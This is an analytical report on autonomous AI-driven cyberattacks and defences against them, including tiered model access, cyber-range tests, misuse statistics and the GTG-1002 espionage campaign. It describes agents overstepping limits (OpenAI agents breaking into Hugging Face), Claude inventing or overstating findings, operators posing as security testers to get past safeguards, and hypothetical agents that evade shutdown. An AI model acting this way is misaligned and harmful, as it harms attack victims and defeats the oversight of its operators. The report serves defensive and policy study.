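# Defences against autonomous AI-enabled cyberattacks, including controls on access to models

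## What an autonomous AI cyberattack is and where it can be stopped

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into or disrupt a computer system against its owner's wishes. Attackers have automated parts of the work for decades. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, reached about a tenth of the computers then on the internet. A worm does only what its author programmed it to do, so defenders who have studied one copy know roughly what the next will do. In an autonomous AI cyberattack, an AI agent (a model connected to tools such as a command line or a browser) chooses and carries out most of the steps during the attack without a person directing each one, and can try a different step when one fails.

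Companies and governments have responded by limiting who may use the strongest models, monitoring how customers use them, checking who rents computing power, patching software faster and looking for intruders inside networks. Whether a measure can work depends a good deal on how far the attack has progressed and how the attacker obtained the model.

### The course of an attack

Attacks by people and attacks by AI agents go through much the same stages. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's advisory body on computer security, describes four. In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about a target from public sources and by scanning its network, and looks for weak points. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use one of them, for instance by sending an email with a malicious attachment.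 In the breach stage, the attacker uses the weak point to gain access. The last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect", covers everything the attacker does from inside: exploring the network, spreading to other machines, securing a way back in, and finally stealing data, altering records or shutting systems down. Administrator accounts are especially valuable to attackers at this stage because they give access to so much else. Many attackers don't choose a particular victim, but scan large parts of the internet and exploit whatever weak points they find.

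Vulnerabilities are flaws in software or in how it is set up, such as a default password that nobody changed. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability to break in or cause disruption, and a patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. When the NCSC wrote, zero-days cost up to hundreds of thousands of pounds each, and mostly the more capable attackers used them. Once a zero-day becomes public, others build it into reusable tools, sometimes within days, and the people at risk are then those who have not installed the patch.

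So far AI has mostly changed the pace of cyberattacks. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 2026 NCSC blog post on attacks run by AI agents, found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents make attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. They can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Because the weaknesses are familiar, organisations that already follow ordinary security practice are in a fairly good position, but the many that got away with neglecting it are now at greater risk.

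### How much of the attack the AI runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs scaffolding, the code that gives it tools and memory and links its steps together. In *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, the scaffold includes every fixed part of an agent outside the model, such as its standing instructions and the code that passes its requests to the tools. Model and scaffolding together make an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can make plans, adapt over many uncertain steps and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Attackers need not write the scaffolding themselves. According to the NCSC, they have adopted frameworks originally built for red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weak points.

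At the lowest level of autonomy, AI only advises. A person asks it to explain a flaw or draft a fraudulent email, then does the rest. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models threats from groups of agents, starts its scale of autonomy at this level, where "a human executes every consequential action". Further up, the AI carries out steps across several services, and a person checks in from time to time to approve or redirect. Near the top, it runs the operation itself, changing live systems and handing subtasks to other agents under a general permission given beforehand. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a running tally of published reports, sorts its 289 cases up to mid-November 2026 similarly. AI assisted a person in 197 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran on its own in 25.

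It is not always clear whether an attack counts as autonomous, as a case from July 2026 shows. The cloud security firm Sysdig announced the first ransomware operation run entirely by an AI agent (ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment). The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) repeated the claim that no human had directly steered it. Days later, Sysdig's Michael Clark explained that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers, as Сизов (2026) reported in Ukrainian in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*. Someone had also given the agent login details for the victim's database, obtained in an earlier break-in. The agent did do the technical work from start to finish, and at one point recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds.

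That counts as an autonomous attack under the definition used here, because the agent chose and carried out most of the steps. It would not meet the stricter definition in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which reserves its term for systems that operate under a state's authorisation and select their own targets from a set, with nobody approving the individual engagement. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers described another operation, by Russian-speaking hackers, as the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Two operations were called the first within five months, probably because people used different criteria. Knowing what the human still had to supply is useful to defenders, because investigators can trace a rented server or a stolen password, and somebody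 can cut it off.

A March 2026 policy report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs, sets a much higher threshold. A HACCA would plan and carry out multi-stage attacks against well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. To keep itself running, it would also find computing power, coordinate its own copies and evade shutdown. Its skill must at least match the middle level of a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which is an operation by about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend. Criminal groups at that level have caused serious disruption, as in the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company.

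July's ransomware agent falls well short of that standard. It got in through publicly known flaws and ran on infrastructure that people had built. The March report projects that HACCAs will arrive between 2028 and 2030. This projection, which the report calls a naive extrapolation, extends past trends in AI's software and hacking abilities and predates the cases of July to November 2026.

### How an attacker comes to use a capable model

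A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* calls a model "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. Companies with frontier models mostly keep the weights on computers they control and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. This lets the company read the traffic and end the service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such releases as "one-directional" because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public.

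An attacker thus has several ways to get a capable model.

- Open an account and hide the purpose. The provider sees every request, and can refuse it or ban the customer.
- Use somebody else's account, with a stolen API key (the secret code that tells the provider which customer to bill) or through a reseller. The provider still sees the requests, but they arrive under the wrong name, so an identity check at sign-up does little good. Resellers already supply attackers, as the NCSC notes, and the ransomware agent in the Sysdig case searched its victim's machine for just such keys. Its haul included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini.
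- Download an open-weight model and run it on private or rented computers. No model provider sees anything. The NCSC names "cheap, capable open models" as one reason why attacks by agents have spread.
- Steal the weights of a closed model. The thief then has a frontier model without its owner's monitoring. The size of the files offers some protection, since they often run to terabytes and a cap on the data leaving a data centre could stretch the theft from days to months. Scaffolding is far smaller and correspondingly harder to guard.
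- Be a state, or work for one, with a model of its own. Training a frontier model from scratch costs more than almost any criminal group could pay, but a few governments could manage it, and no foreign company can then refuse them service.

Attackers can also mix these. The March report describes agents that run on an attacker's own machines and call a stronger commercial model only for the hard parts, such as writing a new exploit. The provider would then see a few isolated requests and little of the rest of the attack.

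A developer's own agents may also attack outsiders during a test or in ordinary work, without any malicious user. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*). Customer checks can't prevent such attacks because no customer is involved. The developer has to contain and watch its own systems, and it may get little warning, since people have fewer chances to step in before harm occurs when agents fail (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The March report treats this as a separate danger from misuse and lists several ways operators could lose control, including an agent that departs from its instructions, an adversary who takes it over, and many agents whose small errors compound.

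### Four layers of defence

The March report groups possible countermeasures into four layers: delay, defend, detect and disrupt. Different parties would have to operate these layers, and few of those parties are accountable to one another.

| Layer | Aim | Examples | Who can operate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Slow the spread of dangerous capabilities | Protecting weights from theft; giving users different levels of access | Model developers, with governments setting or backing the rules |
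| Defend | Leave attackers fewer openings | Safer AI-written code; automated patching; automated test attacks | Software makers and network owners, with public support for the poorest |
| Detect | Notice an attack and recognise an agent behind it | Behavioural signs; decoy systems; shared intelligence | Model providers, cloud and payment companies, network owners, security agencies |
| Disrupt | Stop or hamper an attack under way | Cutting off computing power, accounts, money or network links | Cloud, model and internet providers, banks, police and courts |

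The report proposes delaying wider access only to give others time to prepare. It argues that a permanent ban would be close to unenforceable and would prevent too many beneficial uses. One of its main tools is tiered access, called "differential access" in policy papers, which gives users more or less of a model's hacking ability according to who they are and what they need it for. Tiered access depends on the API, because a provider can adjust or withdraw only what stays on its own computers. It can't restrict an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights or a state that has its own model.

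Hardening the targets works however the attacker obtained the model, and it also works against human hackers. But it depends on defenders such as regional utilities, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, and they struggle to follow even current good practice. Faster discovery of flaws can leave them worse off if they cannot install patches in time, because attackers then have more known flaws to exploit. Security companies also have little commercial reason to serve these defenders, so the report recommends that governments and philanthropists pay for tools that suit them.

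How much of an attack can be detected depends heavily on how the attacker accesses the model. If the attacker uses an API, the model provider can observe much of the activity. If no provider is involved, the remaining evidence is scattered across odd purchases of computing power, unusual payments and strange behaviour inside a victim's network. Different companies hold this evidence, so the report recommends common reporting standards and a central office to combine it. According to the report, it is unclear whether agents leave lasting marks by which they can be recognised. The NCSC says today's attack frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to spot, but warns that stealthier ones may follow.

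Disruption is possible because an agent needs computers to run on. A cloud company can suspend a login or slow down rented chips on fairly weak evidence, and reserve harsher steps, such as cutting the power on site, for a grave and well-supported case. Speed matters because once an agent has spread over several countries and providers, no single company or court can shut it down. Blunt measures also affect bystanders who use the same data centre or network.

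The March report says that many of its measures "remain largely theoretical or untested", especially against agents as capable as HACCAs, and offers them as illustrations. It calls one idea, feeding an attacking agent text that makes it malfunction, a speculative moonshot. To compensate, the report recommends layering the measures, so that an attack that gets past one meets the next. This is sensible, but the layers do not fail independently. An attacker who runs a downloaded model avoids tiered access, the provider's monitoring and the account ban all at once, which leaves only the cloud company, if there is one, and the victim to stop the attack.

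The report ends with seven recommendations, from stronger identity checks on buyers of computing power to rules for states that deploy such agents. Each can be adopted on its own, but the report gives priority to governments tracking what autonomous agents can do and who has them. Without this, governments may fund the wrong defences or be late in funding the right ones.

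## How the threat is measured

Evidence about autonomous attacks comes from tests, from AI companies' records of misuse and from government agencies. Testers have a model attack a simulated network to learn what it can do when nobody stops it. Each AI company investigates customers who break its rules and learns what some attackers try to do with its own models. Agencies hear from victims across a whole country but seldom publish numbers.

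### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to get through. Human professionals need about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* (CTFs are short hacking puzzles). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

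*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of Mythos completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, that gap could easily be luck. AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody had given it access to the network.

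AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. It imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. The builders included many of the defences that security guides recommend, such as a dedicated computer for administrators' work, protected internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. They planted no route for an attacker to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for its domains, and were told only to gain administrator control of the research domain (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

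AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in none. Constantin (2026) gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so these results don't prove a success rate of 100%, but luck can't explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

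GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker cares about the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At a 30% success rate, each success costs more than three times as much as an attempt, but when nearly every attempt succeeds, a success costs little more than one attempt. The lowest level on RAND's five-level scale of attackers is an amateur who spends up to $1,000 over several days. That budget would cover the model usage for about six median GPT-6.2 Astra runs. The usage figures exclude the scaffolding and the difficulty of obtaining such a model with its safeguards off.

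AISI had switched those safeguards off for the test, so the results measure ability and not what an ordinary customer could get from the public product. Zorz lists several other ways in which the range was easier than a real target:

- No security team watched for alerts, and nobody, human or AI, responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation.
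- The systems lacked patches issued since September 2026.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks today. Other limitations mean the test may understate the danger. Better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human adviser could all improve on these results. Real networks also contain old, half-forgotten systems that Zero Energy lacked, and these probably give an attacker more to exploit.

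The lack of a response team seems the most serious gap. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed, and the NCSC describes current attack agents as noisy. Zero Energy is good evidence that careful configuration alone won't keep out a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, but it doesn't show how the same model would fare on a network monitored by people.

Tests on real products give less lopsided results. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, runs FrontierCyber, a suite in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, the top class. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's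 grades apparently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models.

### How fast the ability grows

A range result covers one network at one moment, so researchers compare models over several years using the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. AISI put the horizon for cyber tasks at 1 hour and 20 minutes, using models released up to October 2025, and found that it doubled roughly every eight months. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found a doubling time of about seven months for software engineering tasks. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes on those tasks.

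The March 2026 report on highly autonomous agents (HACCAs) derived its dates of 2028 to 2030 from these two trends, using a target of one month's work, about 192 hours. If a horizon *H* doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target *T* after *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months. The software trend needs 4.9 doublings, or 34 months from December 2025, and reaches the target in the last quarter of 2028. The cyber trend starts from a shorter horizon in mid-2025 and needs 7.2 doublings, or 57 months, so it reaches the target in the second quarter of 2030. If a HACCA needs a horizon of six months instead of one, the window moves to 2030–2032.

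A 50% success rate is a lenient standard for some parts of an attack, because the attacker may get only one try at a step that would alert the victim if it failed. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2's time horizon fell to 55 minutes. Attackers can tolerate more failures when developing an exploit, because they can retry in private as often as their budget allows.

The Last Ones, a cyber range, offers a rough check on the trend in cyber capability. If the length of task that models complete half the time had doubled every eight months, it would have reached 20 hours early in 2028. The later version of Mythos passed that mark on the range in 2026. This suggests that the doubling time in 2026 was shorter than eight months, but ten attempts on one range are too few to estimate a new figure.

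### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI uses test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria:

- Without human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
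- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end.

In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

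Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built an internal test of the same kind from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it discovered and used two zero-days. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. Opening one file in the browser was enough to let the model run commands on the underlying computer. These results are for the version of Astra available to approved defenders, which has fewer restrictions than the default product.

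That is strong evidence of skill at finding zero-days in well-protected software. The evidence for "many" systems is weaker, because the published examples cover browser software and one operating system, and OpenAI doesn't say how many systems would be enough. The company also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision, although it had little commercial reason to reach this verdict, since doing so obliged it to delay parts of the release. Outside backing came three months later, when, according to Constantin, AISI said the Zero Energy results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Those results mainly concern the second criterion, because the models were given a goal and a hardened network but no other guidance.

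### What banned users did with a model

Records of misuse can show what attackers choose to do with a model, which tests can't. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by three Anthropic researchers, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's behaviour to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE, and recorded 13,873 observations. The accounts are not a representative sample of attackers, or even of banned customers, because the researchers picked the ones with enough detail to classify. The study also leaves out anyone who escaped detection, or who used another company's model or an open-weight one.

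Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas in security usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to catch cases such as a person who has built working malware but has no known victim yet. A high score therefore indicates worrying misuse but doesn't predict that an attack will succeed.

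Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. The researchers concede that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at spotting people working inside a victim's network, the share would rise even if attackers had changed nothing. As evidence of a real change, the researchers cite a shift in techniques. Searches for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while tool-building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. But better detection could also produce this shift. The researchers also report that the number of attackers grew, which a rising share within a selected group can't establish.

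Most of these users wanted help with preparation, and 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to spread from machine to machine inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, though part of that gap probably arises because the scoring gives such techniques more weight. The number of techniques used was only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.27) and accounts for about 7% of its variation.

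One account holder, the espionage group GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users had. The group stood out for its orchestration. Its scaffolding let Claude link the stages of an attack and decide during the attack what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for that, so an analyst who counted techniques would have rated GTG-1002 a medium risk. The conclusion that orchestration matters most relies heavily on this one group, but Anthropic has found it convincing enough to adjust its detection systems.

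A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), extends the record to August 2026. Its cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. CyberScoop concluded from the report that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. The account study is consistent with this, since users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score. However, case studies selected by the company itself are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

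### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

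The group built scaffolding around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it mostly to freely available security-testing tools. A person entered the target. The scaffolding then divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The operators also posed as employees of security firms testing defences. Claude surveyed the networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried out stolen logins and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

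Human operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from survey to attack, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. This fits the definition of an autonomous attack used here, although the operators still made the main decisions.

The attackers had to check Claude's work because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported logins that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

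The attackers' pretence of security testing worked long enough for them to get the campaign under way, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. Over the next ten days the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans stopped the attackers from using Claude, but did not remove the access they already had to victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed such access on to other teams, so some intrusions may well have continued after the bans.

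Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Its report names no victims and gives none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other investigators look for the same attackers. AI CERTs, a certification company, noted that some researchers have urged caution because of the lack of independent validation. MITRE has added the campaign to its catalogue, describing the link to China as only "likely", but the entry follows Anthropic's description closely and so adds little independent confirmation.

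The best-known figure is Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in the attack. Anthropic inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. No person works that fast, so the evidence of automation is strong, but the report doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated the percentage. Anthropic also stands to gain from a dramatic story, since it recommends AI to security teams in the same report. On the other hand, it admitted that its safeguards had failed for a time, and it disclosed the AI's invented findings, which make the attack look less impressive. The broad account is credible, and an agent later did similar work in the July 2026 ransomware case, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

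### What the British government sees and expects

In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. The NCSC ties such words to fixed ranges of probability, so "unlikely" left a real chance, and it also warned that technical surprise was likely. By contrast, it thought AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, and the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days. It also expected that some systems would keep pace with the threat but a large proportion would not.

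The prediction about known flaws has held up well. In November 2026 the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and the framework then drawing most attention had reportedly been involved in an October break-in at the European Commission, according to Martin. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. The NCSC believes ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

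Agencies use victims' reports to learn about real damage, which tests and model providers' records cannot show. But a "marked rise" could mean a doubling or a tenfold increase. The NCSC also depends on victims noticing and reporting attacks, so its assessment may leave out the most skilful attackers. Publicity about AI may lead to overcounting if it makes victims quicker to suspect an AI agent behind an ordinary break-in.

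On 1 December, a week after that post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The two posts concern different attackers. The November post, which said that attackers were exploiting nothing new, covers people who use cheap open models or illegally resold access against neglected systems. The December post followed the Zero Energy result, in which the strongest models, with their safeguards off, got through a well-kept network. Restrictions on access are meant to keep the attackers described in November from getting those models. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also warned in November of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

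### The 2028–2030 forecast after the autumn of 2026

These sources use similar words for quite different thresholds, and evidence that a model or an attack has passed one is often of little use in judging whether it has passed the next.

| Threshold | What it requires | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous attack, as defined here | An agent chooses and carries out most steps | None | Passed in real attacks, including GTG-1002 and the July ransomware case |
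| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attack (NCSC) | No skilled person involved during the attack | Unlikely to 2027 | Nearly reached on Zero Energy, with nobody defending |
| "Critical" model (OpenAI) | Either of two abilities, whether or not anyone misuses them | None | Reached by Astra, in OpenAI's judgement |
| HACCA (March 2026 report) | Campaigns of weeks or months against well-defended networks, while keeping itself running | 2028–2030 | Not demonstrated by the tests or cases described here |

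The NCSC's May 2025 forecast now looks doubtful. On Zero Energy, models given only a goal took control of a hardened network without human help, a year before the forecast period ends. It is harder to tell whether anyone has done this to a real victim. The ransomware agent of July 2026 used known flaws and a person chose its victim, so most people wouldn't call the attack advanced. Google described a fully automated operation in November, but there is no agreed test for whether it was advanced, because the NCSC's assessment doesn't define the term.

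The hacking skills that HACCAs need seem to be arriving earlier than forecast. If the cyber horizon was 20 hours in 2026, as the later Mythos result on The Last Ones suggests, a one-month horizon is 3.3 doublings away, or about 26 months at the old pace. That would move the later of the March report's two dates from 2030 to 2028 or early 2029, close to the earlier date. This estimate has all the weaknesses of relying on a single cyber range.

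A HACCA would also have to keep itself running for months without its operators' help. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy tests this, and in GTG-1002 and the July ransomware case people supplied the accounts or servers. Attackers willing to do that work themselves can already use much of the hacking ability. The March report points out that the timing of full independence depends on the slowest-developing skill it requires. A date estimated from hacking tests alone is therefore the earliest plausible one.

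## Giving stronger models only to verified defenders

Under tiered access, an AI company gives people who prove that they do security work a stronger model, or the same model with fewer restrictions. Everyone else gets a version that refuses most hacking tasks. By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran such programmes. They offer a milder version of the access AISI had when it ran OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, where it switched off the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

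### The argument and its premises

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the usual reason for limiting stronger models to verified defenders. The abilities that let a security team find and fix a flaw also let an attacker exploit it, so blocking such work for everyone also blocks defenders. Limiting access to verified defenders is worthwhile if they benefit from the stronger models, if the company can tell them apart from attackers, and if their head start lasts long enough for them to use it.

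Defenders find far more flaws with these models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners in the company's first programme had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026, about two months after it began. But a flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a patch and users install it, and in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that access helps defenders who can also rank their findings and fix them quickly, while those who keep working at human speed will fall behind attackers. Access therefore helps organisations with engineers to spare much more than it helps the rest.

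Telling attackers from defenders is harder, because a request seldom reveals which side the user is on. GTG-1002's operators passed for security testers long enough to start their campaign. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts and found that an attacker's risk score did not depend on whether they used the chat window, the API or the programming agent. The most dangerous users stood out by asking for hands-on work inside a network, but professional testers ask for that as well. Because the study covers only attackers, it cannot show how well any signal separates them from honest testers.

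So the companies look at the person as well as the request. Claude blocked one security researcher's work in the morning, and Anthropic approved the researcher that same afternoon. Writing for AppSec Santa (2026), the researcher described the system as "capability-blind at first contact" and "identity-aware after verification". An identity check establishes who somebody is, which is only indirect evidence of what they will do. Its mistakes add up as a programme grows. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in 1,000 is an attacker and the checks stop nine out of ten of them. A programme with 200 applicants would probably admit no attackers, while one with 100,000 would admit about ten. This is a good reason to give the largest group of members the smallest relaxation of restrictions.

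The head start is the weakest of the three premises. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in early April 2026. Less than three months later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, to everybody (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The gap was shorter still for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI gave to selected organisations in September and promised to paying customers "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). After a general release, verified defenders' remaining advantage is their relaxed safeguards, and it lasts only until attackers get round the safeguards on the public version or obtain an equally strong model without any.

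Some critics think defenders have already lost their head start. One of them, Guillemet, told Cyber Daily that "attackers have had functionally equivalent capability for months," citing a wave of break-ins and the low price of stolen access. These are good evidence that attacks are common and cheap, but weak evidence that attackers have a model comparable to Mythos. The attacks that the NCSC described in November didn't require a model of that class.

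### Choosing how far to restrict a model

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, coined the term "differential access" in 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* offers developers three approaches, from the loosest to the strictest:

- **Promote access.** The developer releases lower-risk abilities openly and encourages important defenders to take them up.
- **Manage access.** The developer controls who gets medium-risk abilities and gives priority to certain defenders.
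- **Deny by default.** Only selected defenders get the riskiest abilities, those on the level of a nation state.

Defenders come first under all three, so that they can prepare before adversaries have something similar.

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out five steps for choosing among the three approaches. The developer first tests the model's hacking ability, including what others could add through further training or scaffolding. It then sets a goal, such as early access for people who look for vulnerabilities. Next, it rates possible defenders on how securely they can use the model and how much society depends on them. It then picks an approach and finally works out the policies and technical controls.

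The two ratings in the third step can easily conflict. A regional hospital, for example, matters a great deal to the people around it but may be unable to protect an account with access to a powerful model from theft. IAPS wants governments to help such defenders with grants, training and technical assistance. The companies have mostly tried to reach them through security products, so that the defenders never handle the model directly.

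Anthropic started close to "deny by default" with Mythos Preview and had moved to managed access by October. OpenAI preferred managed access from the start. In April, when about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its programme, Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

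Anthropic ran two programmes side by side for six months. Project Glasswing gave the Mythos model to organisations that look after critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the founding partners. The Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use the less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged them into one programme with three tiers (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*).

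All three tiers now include Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. Members therefore get the same intelligence with safeguards that interfere less. The size of that reduction depends on the tier, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
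| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

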